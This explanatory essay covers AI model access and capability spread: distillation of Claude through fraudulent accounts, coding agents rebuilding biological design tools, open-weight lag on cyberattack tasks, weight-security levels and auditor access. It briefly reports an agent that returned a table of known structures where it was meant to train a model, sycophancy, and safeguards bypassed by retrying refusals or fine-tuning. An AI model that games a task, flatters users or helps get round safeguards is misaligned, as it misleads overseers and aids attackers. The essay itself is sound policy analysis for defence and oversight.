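In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

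In its simplest form, distillation is fine-tuning on somebody else's answers. The distiller sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the stronger model, collects its answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and trains a weaker model to make those answers more likely:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weaker model's weights. The stronger model's weights don't appear in the formula because the distiller needs only the text that model produces. Carlini and colleagues needed millions of queries to recover one layer of a small private model, and that layer was of little use alone. A distiller who sends a similar number of queries gets a better working model.

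| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

A model can also learn from a stronger model's grades. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude score answers against set criteria so that its own model could learn from the scores. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

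Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, mainly from internet addresses and technical details attached to the requests. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets besides Claude, and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

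### Why refusals may not carry over

A distilled model learns from another model's answers to prompts the distiller chose. If the prompts are about coding and data analysis, the answers will contain few refusals, so the model will learn little about when to refuse. A distiller can also delete any refusals before training. Claude's classifiers and account checks are separate software, so they don't carry over. Anthropic concludes in a post that models built this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is plausible, but the post includes no tests of a distilled model.

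A distiller's choice of prompts also limits which skills it can copy. Anthropic doesn't say that any of the companies asked for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Claude's safeguards would probably have blocked some of those requests. The distilled models could still become more dangerous, because skill at coding and long tasks is useful for attacking software. Better reasoning might also help a model use hazardous knowledge from its own main training. The disclosure is therefore stronger evidence of a risk in computer security than of one in specialist biology.

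Distillation can also copy a model's restraint if the distiller wants it to. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Whether a distilled model refuses to help with a cyberattack therefore depends largely on the safety training its developer adds.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seems to have had little effective safety training. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). This fits Anthropic's warning but doesn't show that distillation was the cause, since a developer can neglect safety training in any model. Testing whether distillation was responsible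 would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without Claude's answers.

### Ordinary practice or attack

In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases and the world-leading abilities of some Chinese models. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement doesn't address the accounts and traffic that Anthropic described. The short interval is weak evidence of independent work, because a company that starts distilling a new model within a day of its launch could release its own soon after.

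After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the response in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The American press has also questioned where standard industry practice ends and wrongdoing begins, as Fortune (2026) did in covering Anthropic's accusation. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to companies using fraudulent accounts and breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Whether distillation is authorised matters for law and commerce but much less for safety. A developer that distils its own model still has to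 make sure the smaller one refuses harmful requests, and an unauthorised distiller could do the same.

Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts, because a request for careful data analysis that looks harmless on its own looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. The company shares signs of distillation with other AI developers and cloud providers, and has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers most often exploited. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Fable's classifiers also send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

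These defences work best against a distiller who has to send many requests. Buying other people's conversations is harder to stop, as Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Real customers may have written those requests for their own purposes, so the traffic need not look unusual. A small campaign aimed at one hazardous skill might also escape notice, but its requests would have to get past the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. General skills such as coding have less protection, because a service can't refuse to provide them without becoming useless.

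Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut US limits on computer chip sales by letting Chinese developers draw on American models' capabilities. Anthropic thinks distillation strengthens the case for those limits, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

### Rebuilding biological tools from a description

Unlike distillation, which requires access to the original model, rebuilding a tool may require only a description of it and suitable data. This matters for specialised biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins, because developers sometimes publish a paper about a tool but keep its code and weights private, and may offer managed access instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends matching access to a tool's risk, verifying users and providing the tool through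 a service with oversight. These controls are much less useful if an outsider can easily build an equivalent.

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether coding agents could do this. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It gave four AI models the task of building and training three tools from scratch:

- a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which the researchers don't name for commercial reasons
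- ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design tool from 2022
- RFdiffusion3, a more complex protein-design tool from 2025, of which the test covered only one basic function

Each attempt had 12 hours on one graphics chip, with training data but no internet access. In half the attempts the agent received the tool's full paper, and in the other half only the abstract. With three attempts for every combination, there were 72 in all. The score was

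$$\text{reproduction fidelity} = \frac{\text{score of the rebuilt tool}}{\text{score of the original tool}} \times 100\%$$

The table gives the average fidelity with the full paper, followed in brackets by the average with only the abstract.

| AI model | Closed-source tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% (102%) | 110% (101%) | 23% (20%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% (101%) | 91% (82%) | Looked up known answers |
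| Kimi K3 | 99% (101%) | 92% (87%) | 0% (0%) |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100% (101%) | 77% (68%) | 18% (2%) |

All four agents matched the closed-source tool on the chosen measure, and Opus 5 did better than the original ProteinMPNN. None clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on that task, but it returned structures from a table of known ones instead of training a model that could generate new ones. The two best attempts by Opus 5 reached about 60%, and their structures were much less varied than the original tool's.

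Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool, so someone trying to reproduce a tool could afford to run several and keep the best. Kimi K3's best attempt at ProteinMPNN reached 98%.

An agent can score high without rebuilding the whole tool. For the closed-source tool, the measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which doesn't show whether any would be useful. Scores above 100% probably mean the agents worked harder on that measure than the original developers had reason to.

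The low scores on RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, are also hard to interpret. Its official training code scored 0% in the same 12 hours, so the failures may partly reflect the limited time and computing power, and an attacker with more of both might do better. On ProteinMPNN, the official code reached 89%, and Opus 5 scored higher by designing its own version to fit those limits.

The full paper made surprisingly little difference. It raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% and had no clear benefit for the other tools. But the agents may have already learned details of the published tools during training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed-source tool. Publishing only an abstract may therefore protect a new tool more than these averages suggest.

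Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself ensure control of a tool's capabilities. Safeguards on the coding agents may not ensure it either. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but four other models accepted it, and two of those are open-weight, so nobody can withdraw them.

### Training data as the harder thing to get

Earlier in 2026, GovAI researchers Righetti, Lukosiute and Black studied a related problem in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. They had an AI engineer with no biology background use a coding agent to retrain Evo 2, a published biological model whose developers had filtered some hazardous material out of its training data. The engineer and the agent recovered some of the missing ability in one weekend for about $760.

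The model improved on the material used for retraining, but its improvement on similar material it hadn't seen was not statistically significant. The engineer also benefited from another team's published training code. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model poses little risk because other public models already perform better. Their main concern is that the agent did most of the difficult work and never refused or asked what the work was for. The retraining results and UK AISI's tests on filtered protein models suggest that filtering gives only modest protection once both the weights and the filtered-out data are public.

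The model in the GovAI case had available weights, whereas the closed-source tool in ReproBAIT had private weights and code. In both cases the agent had suitable training data or could get it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the data, so their experiment doesn't show whether an agent could rebuild a tool whose developer had also kept the training data private.

A model's data can cost far more to produce than its training run. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Its public training database took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. If anyone can download the data behind such a tool, keeping the weights secret protects only the cheaper part. Both teams therefore see controls on hazardous datasets as a promising safeguard.

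It is unclear how much a shortage of data would hinder people trying to rebuild a capability. Righetti and colleagues note that some narrow but dangerous tools might need little data, and that AI agents could assemble new datasets from results scattered through published papers. They recommend giving verified users access to powerful biological models, and screening synthetic DNA orders to make harmful designs harder to build. Verified access is most useful for complex tools or those that depend on private data. For a simple tool with public data, ReproBAIT suggests that verified access may delay an outsider by less than a day of computing.

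Testing agents and biological tools separately may also miss part of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining them may create capabilities that neither shows alone.

### How far open models lag behind

Even if nobody copies or rebuilds a private model, other developers eventually publish one that can do the same things. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured how long this takes in computer security by matching each open model with the closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

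The Institute tested models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. The main simulation had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
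| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The Institute summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time of testing, better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which lagged further behind on the simulated network. The Institute gives that test less weight because there were fewer simulations than narrow tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

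A lag measured this way covers only capabilities that open models have already matched, so it can't predict how long they will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models behind some of the largest jumps the Institute had seen, both in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released three months later, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well below the newest leading models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if Moonshot had collected many examples of ordinary coding but few of advanced attacks.

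An open model that catches up may also be much cheaper to run. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to impede the Institute's tests. V4-Pro refused some narrow tasks, but the Institute got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see the capability coming and ends when it becomes cheap and common:

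$$\text{adaptation buffer} = t_{\text{widely available}} - t_{\text{clearly foreseen}}$$

The Institute's lag is a rough guide to the length of this buffer. The lag starts when a closed model comes out, but the buffer can start earlier if a developer's tests show that the capability is close.

Toner argues that restrictions can't keep a fixed capability scarce forever, because it becomes cheaper to reproduce over time. Suppose it first costs $C_0$ to train a model with that capability, and the cost falls by a factor of $k$ every year. A group with a budget of $B$ can afford to train one after

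$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln k} \text{ years}$$

If the first model cost $100 million and the cost fell threefold a year, a group with $1 million would wait a little over four years to afford an equivalent. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the group would wait two years. The wait is shorter if distillation saves the group some of the work, and it ends immediately if somebody publishes suitable weights.

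In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown write that as efficiency improves and costs fall, more people can reach a given level of performance, but developers can also reach higher levels. Defenders with access to the best models may therefore stay ahead of attackers who use older ones. Toner thinks this helps in some cases but that other defences are still needed.

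The buffer helps most when defenders use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. In computer security, this could mean using the best private models to find and fix flaws before similar open models appear. Project Glasswing followed this approach. Its first partners had Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable.

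The buffer also depends on the safeguards of closed models. If an attacker can jailbreak a closed model on the day it comes out, the months before an open model matches it provide little protection from that attacker. Protection during this period therefore requires both private weights and strong safeguards on the hosted model, even if neither can keep the capability scarce in the long run.

A software company may be able to fix a flaw within a few months, but hospitals and power companies may need much longer to replace old systems. Toner suggests preparing for biological threats by stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly. A buffer of 4 to 7 months would allow little more than a start on this work. The Institute's figures cover only computer security, so the buffer for biology could be longer or shorter.

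Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, but opposes trying to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. As the necessary computing power falls, enforcement would have to reach more people and become more invasive. Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In the second case, defenders might have almost no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

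## Structured-access rules and access for outside testers

Even if keeping weights private protects safety training only temporarily, a developer still has to decide who may use the model, what they may do with it, and who checks that the rules work. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued for handling these decisions through a hosted service. Before then, AI researchers had mostly debated which code and models to publish.

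### The argument for arm's-length use

Shevlane's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large model has many uses, and some of them are harmful.
2. Publishing the model gives up control over all of its uses. Withholding it completely wastes the good ones and keeps outside researchers from studying it.
3. AI software is a tool as well as a piece of information, and people can use a tool without owning a copy.
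4. A developer who runs the model on its own computers can set rules, watch how people use the model and cut off those who break the rules.
5. Users could escape the rules by altering the model or reproducing it, so the developer has to prevent that too.
6. Cloud services give the developer more control over both than software on a user's own machine does, so they are the best way to share a risky model.

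*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) uses Shevlane's definition of structured access, which covers unintentional harm as well as deliberate misuse. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, for example, prohibited targeted political advertising. A single request for campaign text can look innocent, so enforcing such a rule requires knowing who the customer is and what they are building. A host can ask customers for this information, and OpenAI required companies to get approval before building GPT-3 into their products.

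Hosting also addresses what Shevlane calls the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects only when they can no longer reverse them. A host that discovers a serious problem can narrow access to the model or withdraw it.

The argument assumes that the developer can spot violations and wants to act on them. The evidence since 2022 is mixed. Hosts may not notice someone using a copied jailbreak, and distillation and coding agents have made reproduction harder to prevent.

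Structured access also concentrates power in the companies that write the rules. Shevlane responds to this objection by suggesting that developers could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit, and that governments could eventually prohibit some uses. These arrangements would make the rules more legitimate, but someone would still have to detect violations.

### What a thief would get

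Rules on use don't bind someone who steals the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are an attractive target. They result from expensive computing, data collection and research, so a thief gets a trained model without paying to develop it. Running a model also costs far less than training one.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that experts told the company AI would help with weapons mostly through long processes that require repeated interaction, and much less through single facts such as the formula for sarin. Someone who stole the weights could work through those processes with no monitoring and no risk of a ban, whereas someone with a jailbreak has to keep it working through many requests while the host looks for it.

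RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attackers it is likely to stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

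One defence exploits the size of the weights. If a model has $N$ weights, each stored in $b$ bytes, and the developer limits outgoing data to $r$ bytes per second, copying the whole model takes at least

$$t = \frac{N\,b}{r}$$

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If the developer caps outbound traffic at one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to send the weights out, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic had a preliminary limit of this kind in May 2025 and expected to tighten it until undetected theft became very difficult. The limit doesn't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and an attacker might shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first.

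### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, consists of two standards, one for the security of the weights and one for deployment. Anthropic activated both when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but could no longer rule out that it did. The concern was that a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

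The security standard is meant to stop most attempts to steal the weights. It covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted attacks. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic counts any insider as sophisticated if they have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on May 14, 2025. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

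On RAND's scale, this is roughly level 3 against outsiders and weaker against insiders. Anthropic did take some precautions against insiders. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

The deployment standard requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic met it with classifiers, a slower review of past conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a process for fixing weaknesses within days or weeks. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Vetted customers can get exemptions from some classifiers, an arrangement that later grew into the verification programmes for Mythos.

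Although Anthropic lists the two standards separately, the deployment standard depends heavily on keeping the weights private. According to a footnote in the company's policy, the required attack tests may be impossible to pass if Anthropic releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation. However, even perfectly secure weights would not stop a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the system of levels with a looser one. The company promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections, and it recommends that the whole industry adopt security close to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, because less careful competitors would then set the pace. The earlier policy had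 promised adequate protection whatever other companies did. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page on December 2.

### The European code and NTI's tiers

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which might pose large-scale risks. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must maintain that protection until they publish or delete the model's weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

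The code requires safeguards on use to resist jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks well enough for the way the company distributes the model. A company can therefore still publish its weights, but it has to show that the risk is acceptable without relying on a hosted service. The evidence on brief fine-tuning suggests that this would be hard to show for a model with seriously dangerous knowledge.

NTI designed its framework for specialised biological tools, whose developers often want other scientists to have the weights. The framework assigns each tool one of four risk levels, then sets different conditions for receiving the full model and for using it through an API.

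| Risk level | Who may have the code, data and weights | Who may use the tool through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Such users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Such users, if they have a specific project that requires it | Such users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

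If a tool above the lowest level keeps its weights private, it is subject to the looser conditions of the level below. NTI reasons that a host can count queries, screen requests and follow up on suspicious ones. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at level 1, while a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data would be at level 4.

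The checks get stricter as the risk rises. At level 2, an institutional email address and a plausible affiliation may be enough. Level 3 adds a video call or government identification, and signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer also checks the project, for example by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague. Several people NTI interviewed worried that such checks favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

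NTI lets approved users have the weights even at level 4, under a licence that forbids passing them on. Anthropic's vetted customers never receive Claude's weights. NTI's approach makes it easier to reproduce and build on published science, but enforcing the licence can't bring back a leaked copy. For the riskiest tools, NTI suggests a safer option: letting users work with the weights on protected computers that block downloads.

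| Rules | Security of the weights | Safeguards on use | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Stop most thieves, but not targeted state attacks or insiders with access to the weights | Classifiers, monitoring, quick fixes, exemptions for vetted users | May 2025, kept as a minimum in July 2026 |
| EU code | Company names the attackers it must stop; weaker models than existing open ones are exempt | Resistance to jailbreaks and fine-tuning that suits the form of release | July 2025 |
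| NTI's framework | Only users who pass checks receive the weights | Identity checks, monitoring and screening by the host | January 2026 |

NTI also allows for publishing a tool's code and training data while withholding the weights, but notes that this limits access only if training costs too much for most people. Coding agents rebuilt two biological tools for tens of dollars per attempt, so training many small tools probably costs too little for withholding the weights to limit access.

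### What testers miss when they can only send queries

All these rules rely on someone testing whether the safeguards work. Anthropic does much of this testing itself. In October 2026 it reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of having an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programmes combined. But a company has an interest in the result of its own tests, so outsiders need a way to check it.

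Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders can't test a model properly with queries alone. One reason is that a query goes through the whole service, so when a request is refused, the tester can't tell whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it. Fraser and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4o-mini. The distinction matters if the weights leak, because anyone who has them can run the model without the classifier.

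Testing a model through queries can also give a false impression of safety. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its behaviour doesn't solve this, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions each time, and compare the replies. If the replies match, the model may still be sycophantic on other questions. With access to the model's internal signals, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, the auditor has much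 stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

Auditors also benefit from knowing how the company built the model. Training data can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, and records of the company's own tests help outsiders avoid repeating them. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which requires documents and conversations as well as the weights.

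Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they concede that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers of language models. The Scale AI testers later outperformed automated attacks that used the weights. Audits therefore still need skilled people to test the model with prompts, even when auditors have full access.

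The main objection is that auditors might leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Auditors can send their analyses to a remote interface, which runs them on the model and returns only the results. They could develop the analyses on a mock version first.
- They can work at the company's offices, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
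- Contracts and laws can penalise leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

A remote interface needs careful design because some internal signals would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, while a small sample of the weights may be harmless. Casper and colleagues suggest a way to settle disputes over particular requests. They also note that employees already have access to most of these secrets and often move to competitors.

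### Testing altered weights to judge a hosted model

A customer of a hosted service can't change the weights, so it may seem unfair to judge the service by what happens when testers do. The reasoning is that anyone who has the weights can also send the model ordinary text. If $Q$ is the set of query-only attacks, $W$ is the set of all attacks possible with the weights, and $R(a)$ is the dangerous ability that attack $a$ brings out of the model, then

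$$\max_{a \in Q} R(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} R(a)$$

The strongest weight-access attack therefore sets an upper limit on what any query-only attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Testers never know that they have found the strongest attack, so they can only estimate this limit. The estimate seems useful for suppressed knowledge, since fine-tuning almost always matched or beat the text attacks on Che and colleagues' unlearned models.

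| What testers find after fine-tuning | For the hosted service | If the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| The model still can't do the dangerous task | A jailbreak would probably achieve little | Low risk, unless the thief has better data or methods |
| A little training on harmless text restores the ability | The model has the ability, so safety depends on refusals, classifiers and monitoring | Almost no protection |
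| Only long training on specialist material produces the ability | Text alone probably won't bring it out, unless users supply the material in the prompt | Protection lasts until someone gathers the material |

A developer could use such results to decide which models need expensive safeguards. If a fine-tuned version fails at every step of making a weapon, strict classifiers would inconvenience honest biologists for little benefit. If it succeeds, the developer should not be reassured that query tests found no problems, because the next jailbreak may expose the same ability.

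The method has limits. Training on specialist material can teach the model something new, which would make a harmless service look dangerous. Tampering also reveals less about refusals than about knowledge, since a strong multi-turn text attack did about as well as fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' refusal tests. And testers can't learn whether the service's classifiers work by altering weights. They need to attack the complete service, with the safeguards customers face.

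### A research interface

Bucknall and Trager reviewed which kinds of access published safety studies had used and interviewed AI researchers about what access they needed. They aimed for "minimally sufficient access", meaning enough for a given project and no more.

Researchers needed very different kinds of access. Most tests of a model's behaviour required only sending it prompts, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, often required reading and changing its internal signals. Some researchers had dropped projects, including some on behaviour that only the largest models show, because they couldn't get suitable access to those models. Others ran experiments but couldn't explain the results, because the company hadn't disclosed how it built or trained the model.

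Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a separate API for trusted researchers, with these features:

- clear information about which model the researcher is using, its size and its training
- the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and a choice of how it selects among them
- old versions that stay available after newer ones come out
- fine-tuning, with details of how the company carries it out
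- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or safety training

The last feature would help with the central problem in comparing safeguards, which is that the models being compared differ in many ways besides their safety training. A researcher who could attack the same private model before and after safety training could measure what the training added.

Commercial services have moved away from this list in some respects. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform and retiring GPT-4.1, so researchers who used a fine-tuned version of the model won't be able to repeat their studies. Token scores helped Carlini and colleagues recover one layer of a private model. That is a good reason to withhold the scores from anonymous customers, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a known researcher whose queries the company can log and limit.

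### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 several companies began offering a few outsiders much deeper access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had committed the company to embedded evaluators earlier that autumn.

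An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains why it isn't enough to test the finished model through a chat window. A model may cause harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on how well the company monitors and responds to its models.

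Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started receiving this access and would publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have Anthropic equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Some redaction is hard to avoid because a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers, but readers then have to trust Anthropic not to remove findings that are merely embarrassing.

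OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

These arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators may see, how they report or who pays them. Who pays matters for evaluators' independence. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also helps businesses deploy AI, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,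 Anthropic proposes that the law require leading developers to have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

Embedding evaluators also creates a security problem. Anyone who can request access to systems that process the weights is among the insiders ASL-3 security isn't meant to stop. A remote interface or supervised sessions would reduce that risk, and most of the evaluators' work doesn't require a copy of the weights.

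### The case for open weights

Even when selected evaluators get generous access, most researchers get none. Anyone can study a published model without asking its developer, choose their own questions and publish the results without redactions. Much of the best evidence about safety training exists because developers published their models. Che and colleagues could fine-tune unlearned models because Meta had published Llama 3, and Weng and colleagues could compare attacks on erased image models because Stable Diffusion was public. Other teams can repeat both experiments on the same weights.

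Open release also helps people who can't afford to train a large model. Shevlane notes that universities no longer have the computing power to compete with industry, and thinks their strength is in studying models companies build. A small firm can adapt an open model to compete with a larger company's service. Competition can also lower prices, as DeepSeek V4-Pro's low running costs suggest.

Users who have the weights can also keep sensitive data on their own computers, train the model however they like and use it for as long as they want. Fable's suspension in June 2026 showed that its customers had no assurance of continued access.

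Restricting access sacrifices these benefits, and *Position Paper* (2024), an analysis of how to govern access to models, warns that excessive caution means forgoing significant benefits. But the freedoms that help an independent researcher also help an attacker. Fewer people can use open weights than their supporters sometimes suggest. NTI points out that running a downloaded tool takes technical skill and computing power, so a well-designed API may be more useful to a scientist who has neither.

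The case for open release is therefore strongest for models that add little to what an attacker can already do. The EU code's exemption from its security requirements follows similar logic, because an attacker gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download. A developer could apply the same test before publishing an older model. But this approach lets the least cautious developer set the standard, since each dangerous model published makes it easier to justify publishing the next.
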